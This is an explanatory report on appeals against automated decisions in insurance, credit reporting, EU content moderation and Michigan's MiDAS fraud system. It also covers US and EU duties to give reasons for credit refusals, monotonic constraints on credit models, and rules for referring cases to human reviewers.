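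The 2019 audit includes two cases in which somebody traced an error to the software. In one, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a patient's radiation therapy because it had no prior authorisation on file. The clinic disputed this and sent a screenshot of the approval. The insurer found that its system had misread the approval's dates, so it paid the claim and updated the system. In the other, an insurer discovered a fault only because the inspector general asked for the file on a $108 physiotherapy claim. Its system had failed to send certain claims to staff for checking, and the same fault may have affected 163 other claims. Both faults were in billing software, so these cases are not evidence of whether appeals improve a model's predictions. But they show that a recurring fault can be found through a dispute over one small bill, or through a random check when nobody has disputed it.

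It is harder to tell whether insurers have learned from appeals more generally, because an overturn rate can stay high even when errors fall. Lender A, for example, could halve its errors, from 300 to 150, and still lose 60% of its appeals. So although the insurers' overturn rate stayed above 80% every year from 2019 to 2024, that doesn't show that they failed to learn.

### Credit reports

Disputes over credit reports most closely match the case of the woman whose file contained a stranger's missed payment. They concern the data that lenders' models use, not the models themselves.

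The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, avoided most of the self-selection problem in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. It recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public, and a researcher helped each of them check their reports from the three big credit bureaus, for a total of 2,968 reports. People who found possible errors were encouraged to dispute them, and the company behind the FICO credit score then recalculated their scores.

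Four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to their credit report. But a bureau corrected an error for only one in five of all study participants, and about one in ten saw their score change. One in twenty had a score change of more than 25 points on at least one report. The FTC estimated that 5% of people had errors that could make loans or insurance more expensive.

These figures still depend on the bureaus' willingness to admit mistakes. For its final report in 2015, the FTC followed up with the people whose disputes were unresolved, and most believed that at least one disputed item was still wrong. Some may have been mistaken, but the bureaus may also have rejected valid disputes.

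Complaints have grown sharply since then. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that passes complaints to companies and publishes the results, received about 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of them (88%) concerned credit reporting, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In 2019 the CFPB received little more than 150,000 credit reporting complaints. These numbers don't give an appeal rate, because one person can complain about several companies at once, and firms that charge people to clean up their credit records also send complaints in bulk.

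The share of complaints that credit bureaus resolve in the customer's favour has changed too quickly for changes in the accuracy of credit files to explain. ProPublica (2026), a non-profit news organisation, found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in fewer than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax's rate showed no similar fall.

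In early 2025 the Trump administration stopped most of the CFPB's work. Equifax had just agreed to a legally binding order to improve how it handled disputes, while the other two bureaus had not. The bureaus blame the many illegitimate complaints, and TransUnion says it changed how it treats those from third parties. Illegitimate complaints alone can't easily explain why Equifax's rate held up, but three companies are too few to prove that the order was the reason. The CFPB stresses that the bureaus corrected more records in 2025 than in 2024, when they closed over 1.3 million complaints with some non-monetary relief. This is compatible with ProPublica's finding because the number of complaints had doubled.

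One of ProPublica's cases shows how little a review can involve. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score because of her former husband's $240,000 student loan. The company managing the loan confirmed in writing that she didn't owe it. All three credit bureaus still said they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If each worked eight hours a day for 250 days without help from software, they would have had about 32 seconds for each item. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff.

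Bureaus also record too little for anyone to learn from the complaints. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) analyses responses from January 2024 to June 2025. In these responses, bureaus can report that a disputed item was the mistake of the company that supplied it, such as a bank or debt collector, but only Equifax did so. Without that information, nobody can tell from the reports whether, say, one debt collector is behind thousands of false entries. The CFPB also found that bureaus had sent some replies more than 1,000 times in nearly identical form. About 90% of the people complaining said they had already disputed the item, but Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%.

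The regulator ordered the only documented redesign here. Under the order, Equifax paid $15 million and agreed to improve its online dispute form, stop relying on faulty information from creditors, and stop automatically dismissing repeat disputes. These changes affect how Equifax handles disputes but don't necessarily prevent the errors that cause them.

### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Platforms must consider these complaints free of charge and may not leave them entirely to software. In the first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not give the total number of decisions,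 so these figures don't show what share was appealed. It also does not separate automated decisions from human ones.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

The records of one of these bodies show how much an overturn rate depends on which decisions it counts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't send the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Including these raises the overturn rate to 88%. Neither figure measures how often the platform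 was wrong, and developers can't learn from a default decision what went wrong.

Developers could learn from complaints under the DSA about both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up, whereas appeals against refused loans cover only mistaken refusals. People who report a post can challenge the platform's decision to leave it up, and these challenges made up 39% of the centre's eligible disputes. Where it could see the content, the centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases, compared with 52% of cases about removed content.

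It is unclear whether developers learn from appeal records. The centre found recurring problems, such as platforms leaving up hateful posts that people had reported. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases. But its decisions aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's picture, which it had removed for nudity although the nipples were blurred, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. Neither case shows that the platform changed how it judges similar posts. The platforms' first standardised reports were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). These reports should at least make the platforms' appeal figures easier to compare.

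### Michigan's MiDAS

An automated system can also fail on a large scale before appeals stop it. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing what claimants said with what employers reported. Until August 2015, it often issued fraud findings without any staff member reviewing the case.

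Some false fraud findings arose because employers reported pay by the quarter and MiDAS could spread it evenly over the weeks. A woman might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lose her job and then claim benefits, truthfully reporting no further pay. Averaged over 13 weeks, her earnings would be $400 a week, so she would appear to be hiding income in every week she claimed. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. People found to have committed fraud had to repay their benefits and could also face a penalty of four times the amount.

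The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from this period. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. These figures are much closer to true error rates than those from insurers or platforms, because the agency did not wait for people to appeal. For the same reason, the review produced no appeal rate or overturn rate to compare with theirs. The lower error rate in cases involving staff may mean that they caught some mistakes, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random.

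Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. The agency therefore could not judge from the lack of appeals whether its findings were right. Lawsuits and press coverage did more than individual appeals to force a change. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015, lawmakers later reduced the penalties, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

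### Does review improve first decisions?

Researchers have studied human adjudicators to test whether checking decisions improves them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, and dissatisfied veterans can appeal to a federal court. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

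The lawyers saw a random selection of drafts, so the other drafts served as a control group. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the board or sent a case back.

The researchers blame the programme's incentives. The lawyers were supposed to correct errors, but each error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the board reported. The board claimed to be 94% accurate, a figure the study rejects. David Ames, one of the researchers, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws* (2019). Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave the board no reason to improve. A related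 paper, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, describes similar trouble at three federal agencies, which spent years trying to balance the quality of their decisions against how many they made. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later found that the veterans' board still hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

The study is only an analogy, because it concerns human judges and tests review before the decision, not appeals by the people affected. Comparing individual cases alone could also miss some learning, because a judge who learned from a correction would write better drafts whether or not the lawyers selected them for review.

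Correcting errors found on appeal might work better with software than it did with judges, because a repair to a program changes every later decision, while a letter to one judge may change only that judge's habits. But the board's lawyers wrote directly to the judge who had made the mistake. At a lender, the officer who reverses a refusal may never have met the people who built the model.

### How an appeal reaches a developer

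Developers can use a reversal only if somebody records why it happened. If a decision was reversed because the applicant sent a missing payslip, the application form needs to be clearer. If the system misread an approval date, the software needs to be fixed. A reversal made only to avoid an outside review may require no change. KFF notes that federal rules require American insurers to publish their overturn rates but don't require them to report the reasons for individual reversals.

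Even well-kept records of appeals will miss some faults. A woman whom a model scores too low because of her postcode can't see that other people from the area have the same problem. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, make this point using Australian administrative law, where individuals can appeal and an ombudsman can investigate patterns that no single case would reveal. They suggest that audits may be better than appeals at finding discrimination built into an algorithm.

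The reasons for reversals also have to reach the company that built the software, which is often not the one handling appeals. One lender can easily overlook ten complaints a year from applicants blamed for a stranger's missed payment, but a vendor that received coded reasons from 30 such lenders would see 300 complaints pointing to the same name-matching software.

Vendors sometimes withhold the information people need to contest a decision. Lyons and colleagues describe how Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers and ended some of their contracts. The company treated its code and methods as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union won in court because the teachers couldn't meaningfully challenge their ratings. People who can't find out how a system reached its result also can't tell its developers what it got wrong. Landau and colleagues therefore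 recommend that government contracts require vendors to make their systems contestable and stop them from using trade secrecy to block challenges. A contract could also require the agency to tell the vendor why it reversed decisions, and require the vendor to respond.

Finally, for developers to learn from appeals, somebody has to lose money when a decision is wrong. A Medicare insurer that reverses a refusal pays to handle the appeal and for treatment it might have had to cover anyway. It keeps whatever it saves on the nearly nine in ten refusals that nobody appeals. Michigan's agency collected penalties from people it had falsely accused, and the state paid for the mistakes only years later.

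Suppose a vendor had to pay lenders €100 for every reversal its software caused, and fixing the name-matching fault cost €20,000. The vendor might leave the fault alone if one lender had ten reversals a year, because it would pay only €1,000. With 300 reversals a year across 30 lenders, it would pay €30,000, so fixing the fault would recover the cost of the repair within a year.

If the organisation that pays such a charge also decides the appeals, it can save money by upholding refusals it should reverse. The veterans' board faced a similar conflict of interest when it reported its own accuracy. An outside reviewer would need to decide the appeals, or at least recheck a random sample of those the organisation rejects.

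## Does the duty to give reasons make models less accurate?

People need to know what to dispute before they can appeal, so the right to contest usually comes with a duty to give reasons. That duty might make models less accurate. A lender can state only the reasons it can extract from its model, and some models predict well by combining hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can explain in a letter. If lenders have to give up those models, they may refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who will default. Wallace and Castro expected the needs of reviewers to push developers towards simpler models, but a duty to explain could have that effect even if nobody reviews the decisions.

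American credit scoring is the longest-running test. Lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, and the federal law behind this duty includes no right to a human reviewer, so its effects come from the reasons alone. But Congress imposed the duty nationwide, so there is no similar group of lenders free to use models they couldn't explain to compare them with. Most of the evidence on how the duty affects accuracy is indirect and comes from tests on loan records and from economic theory.

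### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and other characteristics. In 1976, Congress added the duty to give reasons. It applies when a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must send a notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the application, with either the specific reasons or instructions for getting them.

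Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires the lender's letter to give the principal reasons for the decision. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If it uses a scoring system, it may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal one because it looks odd. For example, if an applicant lost points for driving an old car and that was a principal reason, the lender has to write "age of automobile".

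However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* suggests that this flexibility may help lenders that use AI models, because they may know which variables mattered even when their connection to credit risk isn't clear to the applicant.

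The Senate report on the 1976 amendments argued that lenders who had to explain their refusals would discriminate less. It also said applicants would learn how to improve their credit and would correct mistakes in the information lenders had used. A lender with a slightly less accurate model can still make better decisions if its notices lead applicants to correct enough of these mistakes.

Lender A in the earlier example wrongly refused 300 people, and half of them objected after receiving its clear letters. If it had given no reasons and only 2% had objected, it would have received six objections. Giving reasons therefore led to 144 more corrections, assuming that reviewers decided every objection correctly. Lender A could switch to a more explainable model that left up to 144 more errors uncorrected and still be no less accurate overall than if it had given no reasons. ECOA doesn't entitle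 American applicants to a review of their refusal, but they can dispute a false record with the credit bureau and apply again.

### Reason codes from a scorecard

The reasons for a scorecard's decision are easy to find because the score is the sum of the points for each factor. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and requires 180 points, and one applicant gets 165.

| Factor | Maximum points | His points | Gap from maximum | Average of people who just passed | Gap from that average |
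|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 100 | 40 | 60 | 48 | 8 |
| Card balances | 80 | 70 | 10 | 79 | 9 |
| Time in current job | 60 | 55 | 5 | 54 | none |
| Total | 240 | 165 | 75 | 181 | |

Write m<sub>j</sub> for the most points anyone can get on factor j and s<sub>j</sub> for the points the applicant got. The gap is

g<sub>j</sub> = m<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>,

and the lender lists the factors with the largest gaps first. The man's gaps are 60, 10 and 5, so his letter gives payment history as the main reason, followed by card balances and time in his job.

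Each gap is exactly how much his total would rise if he earned the maximum on that factor and nothing else changed. For payment history, that is 60 points. But he needs only 15 more, which he could also get by earning the maximum on the other two factors. The factor on which he lost the most points may not be the easiest to improve. He could pay down a credit card next month, whereas a missed payment may stay on his file for years.

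The ranking also depends on the lender's point of comparison. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, lenders may compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. They may also use another method if it gives substantially similar results.

The last two columns of the table use invented averages for people who just passed. Nearly all of them had low card balances, but most had some blemish on their payment history. Compared with them, the man falls 8 points short on payment history and 9 on card balances, so card balances become the main reason even though his file and score are the same. A lender that measures gaps from the maximum would have to check that its method doesn't often give different reasons from this comparison.

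### The 2022 circular and its withdrawal

In a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, no input adds a fixed number of points to the score. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The circular said that ECOA still applies to these lenders and that not understanding their own model is no defense. They may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

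The CFPB did not ban machine learning, and it left room for post-hoc explanations, which are approximations of a complex model's behavior made after the model is built. But lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, and the CFPB warned that this might be impossible with some models. In a follow-up, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that ticking reasons on the regulation's sample form was enough only if those reasons were specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

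Both circulars are on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, among the 67 documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The CFPB explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

Lenders still have to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal didn't change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations, and that the CFPB didn't criticise the reasoning of any particular document. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes to the rules on unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the rules on notices.

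The CFPB may have returned to its old position. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency restated the duty in a new circular in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools, and the column is weak evidence of what the CFPB did. Lenders have the same duty under the statute either way. But the CFPB announced in 2025 that it would cut its enforcement back to what the law requires, so a lender that gives inaccurate reasons may be less likely to get caught.

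The duty to give reasons evidently did not stop some car lenders from using very complex models. According to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, CFPB examiners found lenders whose scoring models had more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not checked that their methods for selecting reasons gave accurate results, so applicants may have received wrong reasons. Someone who gets a wrong reason could spend a year fixing a problem that never affected their score.

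### Monotonic constraints

Developers can also restrict a complex model so that they can derive reliable reasons from it. The usual restriction is a monotonic constraint, which allows the model's output to move in only one direction as a given input rises.

Without such a constraint, a model can learn implausible patterns. Suppose its training data include 400 borrowers with two missed payments, of whom 60 defaulted, and 40 with three, of whom two defaulted. The model may then treat a third missed payment as a sign of lower risk. If the true risk in both groups were 15%, a default rate this low among the 40 would still occur about one time in twenty, so a model with a thousand inputs will probably pick up several such flukes. The lender would then have to tell a borrower with two missed payments that they counted against her, even though a third would have raised her score.

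Let f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) be a credit score that is higher for safer borrowers. The score is monotonically increasing in input j if

f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>j</sub> + d, …, x<sub>n</sub>) ≥ f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>j</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

for every d > 0 and every combination of the other inputs. For inputs that should lower the score, such as missed payments, the inequality points the other way.

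A neural network doesn't meet this condition automatically. A small one with a single hidden layer calculates

f(x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> v<sub>k</sub> h(Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>kj</sub> x<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>),

where k numbers the hidden units, the v, w and b are values that the network learns, and h is a function that never falls as its input rises. When x<sub>j</sub> increases, it pushes the score up through some hidden units and down through others, depending on the sign of v<sub>k</sub>w<sub>kj</sub>. If v<sub>k</sub>w<sub>kj</sub> ≥ 0 for every k, no unit can push the score down, and the condition holds. Developers can enforce this during training. It is stricter than necessary, because a network can also be monotonic when its upward pushes always outweigh the downward ones.

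### The Equifax patents

The credit bureau Equifax describes another method in a family of patents that dates back to a March 2015 filing, seven years before the circular. Equifax's *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment* ties the constraint directly to adverse action codes, the industry's name for the reason codes in these notices. According to Equifax, lenders' methods for assigning codes with older statistical models may not work with machine learning, because a neural network's score can rise and then fall as an input increases. Codes that ignore this may be inaccurate.

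Developers first look at how each variable relates to the odds of repayment and try to make the relationship monotonic, for example by grouping values into bands or capping extreme ones. They can drop variables for which this doesn't work. They then build the network and check whether the score moves in the right direction as each remaining variable changes. If it doesn't, they can remove the variable or change the number of hidden units or layers, then check again. The finished network provides both the score and the codes.

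This is good evidence that the duty changed how at least one company designed its models. The duty might also reduce accuracy, since a variable that developers discard because it isn't monotonic may still help to predict default. Equifax states that neural networks can outperform logistic regression, the standard method behind credit scorecards, while still giving accurate codes. But Equifax sells credit scores and wrote this to support a patent. Beating logistic regression also doesn't show how much better the network would have done without the monotonicity constraint.

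### What the constraint costs

Koklev (2025) made that comparison in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, using five public credit datasets and a different type of model, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Ranking accuracy was measured by AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and was greatest on small datasets where the constraints covered many of the inputs.

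A 0.2% loss would lower a model's AUC from 0.78 to about 0.778, which few lenders would notice. A 2.9% loss would lower it to about 0.757, which is more serious than it sounds because it removes about 8% of the model's advantage over chance (0.023 out of 0.28). But the missing data in Chien and colleagues' simulation reduced AUC by more than four times as much.

The constraint reduces accuracy most when the true relationship reverses direction. Suppose the risk of default is 12% for people with no credit accounts, 5% for people with three and 11% for people with twelve, and the groups are the same size. If the model may never lower the score as the number of accounts rises, the best it can do is assign a risk of 8% to both of the last two groups. The lender in the earlier example broke even at a default rate of about 9%, so it would approve the people with twelve accounts, expecting a profit,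 and lose €8,400 on every 100 of them.

A good developer can avoid this loss by replacing the number of accounts with two inputs, one for whether the applicant has fewer than three accounts and one for how many they have above three. The score falls as either input rises, so the model satisfies the constraint and can still rate people with three accounts as the safest. The reason codes also improve, because the letter can tell applicants whether they have too few accounts or too many. This takes time and some knowledge of credit, and nobody could do it by hand for each of a thousand inputs.

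The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that choosing a model simple enough to explain usually means losing much accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of well-defined, meaningful features. Credit files mostly fit that description. The argument is weaker for raw data such as years of bank transactions, where a complex model may find patterns that nobody thought to define as features.

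### Should regulators ban complex models?

Even if complex models predict better, a regulator might prefer simple ones because it can check them. The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess analysed this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). In their model, a lender designs an algorithm, and a regulator with somewhat different goals oversees it. For instance, the lender may care only about profit, while the regulator also cares about racial disparities or how often the algorithm makes a certain kind of mistake.

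The regulator can take in only a limited amount of information about the algorithm. It can therefore either require algorithms simple enough to understand completely, or allow complex ones and choose which of their properties to check.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess showed that banning complex algorithms is inefficient when the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's and complex algorithms perform sufficiently better than simple ones. As a simplified example, suppose a complex model would make 2,000 fewer errors than a simple one in 100,000 decisions, but the lender tunes it in a way that wrongly refuses 500 extra people from a group the regulator wants to protect. If the regulator considers each of those refusals as bad as two ordinary errors, they count as 1,000 errors, and the complex model is still better. If there were 1,500 such refusals, they would count as 3,000 errors, and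 the regulator should insist on the simple model.

The gains also depend on what the regulator checks. Many explanation tools summarise a model's behaviour across all applicants, and Blattner, Nelson and Spiess found that basing regulation on such summaries is generally inefficient. In the example, the 500 refusals are 0.5% of all decisions, so a summary that correctly reproduces 99% of the model's decisions could miss them all. A regulator that compares the rate of wrongful refusals between groups would be far more likely to find them, even without understanding the rest of the model.

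They then tested the theory on consumer lending data. Complex models under this kind of targeted oversight served both the lender's interests and the regulator's goals better than simple, fully transparent models did, so requiring simplicity in this setting would have made both parties worse off.

This result counts against laws that would limit lenders to simple models, but ECOA leaves the choice of model to the lender and requires accurate reasons for each refusal. Also, the study is about explanations for regulators, who can examine thousands of decisions at once. A refused applicant sees only the decision about her, and a comparison of error rates between groups wouldn't tell her whether the lender had mistaken her for somebody else.

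### The cost of a rule that fits in a sentence

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, by the marketing researcher Walter Zhang, estimates how much profit a company would lose under a much stricter duty: choosing customers only by a rule that it could state in a sentence. An invented example of such a rule is "we send the offer to people who bought something in the past year and live more than ten miles from a shop".

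Zhang used data from a field experiment in which a retailer of durable goods sent price promotions to customers. The best rule of this kind produced 7.5% less expected profit than the best unrestricted model, a difference of 23 cents per customer.

Finding the rule directly from the data also worked better than training a complex model and then looking for a one-sentence rule that approximated it. A developer who knows about the duty from the start should therefore lose less accuracy than one who has to explain a finished model.

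Zhang's figure is probably a poor guide to what lenders lose. Choosing who gets a discount is a different problem from predicting who will repay, and the study measured profit rather than accuracy. The restriction was also much tighter than ECOA's, because Zhang's retailer had to fit its whole policy into one sentence. Under ECOA, a lender can use a model of any size as long as it can name the main factors behind each refusal. The 7.5% figure is better evidence of what companies would lose if lawmakers required rules that customers could apply themselves.

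### What Europeans can ask for

European law requires a different kind of explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. CK asked for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the dispute over what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose reached the EU's highest court.

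The court's ruling of 27 February 2025 entitled CK to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome.

A company can follow this last suggestion without making its model simpler or less accurate. It only has to change an entry and run the model again. For the man with 165 points, the lender could test the effect of one fewer missed payment or a lower card balance, and it could do the same with a network that has 2,000 inputs. Choosing which changes to report is difficult, because with a complex model there may be thousands of ways to reach the cut-off.

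Dun & Bradstreet also argued that the information was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that invests in a better model can therefore still keep its formula from competitors in many cases, but it can't decide for itself that secrecy outweighs the duty to explain.

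A US lender has to name the principal factors behind a decision but not how they affected the result. A European lender must explain how it used the person's data, although the court left open how much detail this takes. Neither the US nor the European duty requires a model simple enough for a person to work through with a calculator.

### Reasons that help people contest a decision

A lender can meet either duty with a standard explanation tool and still leave an applicant unable to challenge the decision. One popular family of tools uses Shapley values, which give each factor's average effect over every order in which the factors could change. The results are easy to misread when factors interact.

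Suppose a complex model gives a man 165 points, and he again needs 180. He would get 170 with no card debt, 168 with a longer record in his job, and 185 with both, because the model treats the combination as especially safe. Removing the card debt adds 5 points if it is counted before the longer job record and 17 if it is counted after, an average of 11. The longer job record adds 3 or 15, an average of 9. The letter therefore gives card debt as the main reason. If the man pays off his cards and applies again, he gets 170, which is still too low.

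In this example, the tool correctly divided 20 points between two factors, but the man wanted to know what would get him the loan. Monotonic constraints wouldn't have helped, because the score already rises with each improvement. The counterfactual explanation the EU court suggested would have helped him more, because the lender could have told him that he needed both improvements.

Other tools can misdescribe the model itself. Rudin points out that an approximation can't match a complex model everywhere, or it would be the same model. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. A simple approximation may be especially likely to fail on an unusual file, such as one that mixes two people's records. The CFPB gave its warning about checking post-hoc explanations for this reason, but its current guidance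 no longer includes that warning.

Finally, even a perfect explanation of the model can leave a false record undiscovered. If a lender tells the woman whose file contains a stranger's missed payment that her "payment history" was the main reason for its decision, it has described its model correctly, but she might assume that she once paid a bill late and forgot. To see the mistake, she needs the entry itself, with the date, the amount and the name of the company that reported it. Thornhill made the same objection to vague notices in Colorado.

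From January, Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Disclosing the data doesn't limit the kind of model a bank can use, so it shouldn't make predictions less accurate. But if a model uses a thousand inputs, the customer may get a very long list. False entries would be much easier to find if the bank ranked the list by each entry's effect on the score.

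## How do developers build systems whose decisions can be reviewed?

A ranked list of the data behind a refusal may help an applicant find a false entry, but the lender also needs a system that can accept her correction and act on it. The lender must also decide which cases its staff will review when nobody has complained. Researchers have worked on that choice since at least 1970, long before the GDPR, because reviewers are expensive and every model's predictions are uncertain in some cases. The law has had more influence on other parts of the engineering, such as a way for applicants to submit new evidence.

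### Which cases should a person see?

Suppose a model can estimate p, the probability that its own decision in a case is right. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, h the probability that a reviewer gets the case wrong, and c the cost of the review. The system should refer the case to a person when

(1 − p)L > hL + c.

A case should go to a person when the expected cost of letting the model decide is higher than the expected cost of a review. If an error costs €1,000, reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases and a review costs €20, the expected cost of a review is €120, including reviewers' errors. This means referring cases where the model's confidence is below 0.88. Referring a case saves €80 on average at a confidence of 0.80, but adds €70 at 0.95.

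Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave this rule its formal basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, and their analysis can easily include a charge for each review. An older approach, dating back to Chow (1970), applies the same fixed charge to every referral, regardless of who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate the problem with the example of a model that is bad at recognising a rare, unpigmented kind of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should decide even when its confidence is low. Similarly, if loan officers are wrong about 25% of self-employed applicants, the lender should lower its threshold for that group from 0.88 to 0.73.

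The rule also depends on whose losses count. The lender in the earlier examples earns €400 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default, so it refuses anyone whose chance of repaying, q, is below about 91%. If its officers are wrong 10% of the time about good and bad borrowers alike, it saves money by referring a refusal only when

400q > 40q + 400(1 − q) + 20,

which means when q is above 55%. Now add the €1,400 in extra interest that a wrongly refused applicant pays elsewhere. A wrongful refusal then costs €1,800 in total, and a review is worthwhile whenever q is above 21%. A lender that counts only its own money would therefore leave many refusals to the model that a legislator would want a person to check. (An error rate of 10% is generous, given how reviewers have performed in experiments.)

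A model's confidence score also can't show whether a record is false. If the model recommends with 95% confidence refusing the woman whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, her case never reaches a person. Under EU law, the refusal would remain a solely automated decision, even if the lender referred many doubtful cases to reviewers. Referral can therefore supplement review on request but can't replace it.

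### Learning to defer

Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible on its own and then decide which cases to refer to a human reviewer. In the approach Madras and colleagues called "learning to defer", developers choose the model and the referral rule together to minimize the errors of the whole system, including the reviewer's.

An invented example shows why this can help. A lender receives 1,000 applications, 600 from salaried people and 400 from the self-employed. Its officers judge 95% of the salaried applicants correctly, and 70% of the self-employed. The lender wants a simple model, which its developers can fit well to only one of the groups.

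| | Right about salaried applicants | Right about self-employed applicants | Errors if the model decides everything | Errors with the best referral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to salaried applicants | 90% | 65% | 200 | 150 |
| Model fitted to self-employed applicants | 60% | 85% | 300 | 90 |

Developers who test each model without the officers would choose the first model. But the officers are more accurate than that model on both groups, so the best referral rule sends them every file, leaving the model unused. The second model performs much worse alone, but it can handle the self-employed while the officers handle the salaried. With it, the combined system makes 90 errors instead of 150, and the officers read 600 files instead of 1,000.

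This approach works less well when the officers are away. If the second model has to decide every case, it makes 300 errors, 100 more than the first would have made. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against joint training for this reason, since real teams work shifts and take days off. The system it proposes has three separate parts. One predicts the right decision, another predicts how likely each reviewer is to get a given case right, and the last assigns cases within each person's workload. The system can learn from records in which only one reviewer looked at each case, which is what most organisations have. In tests on fraud alerts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated.

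An organisation with too many cases and too few experts would want these methods even without a review rule. Mozannar and Sontag point to online platforms, which already used software to remove the obvious cases and sent the rest to moderators, and to radiology, where a model could sort X-rays before a specialist saw them. A review rule may give an organisation another reason to build such a system, but the research is not evidence that it did.

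### When reviewers run short of time

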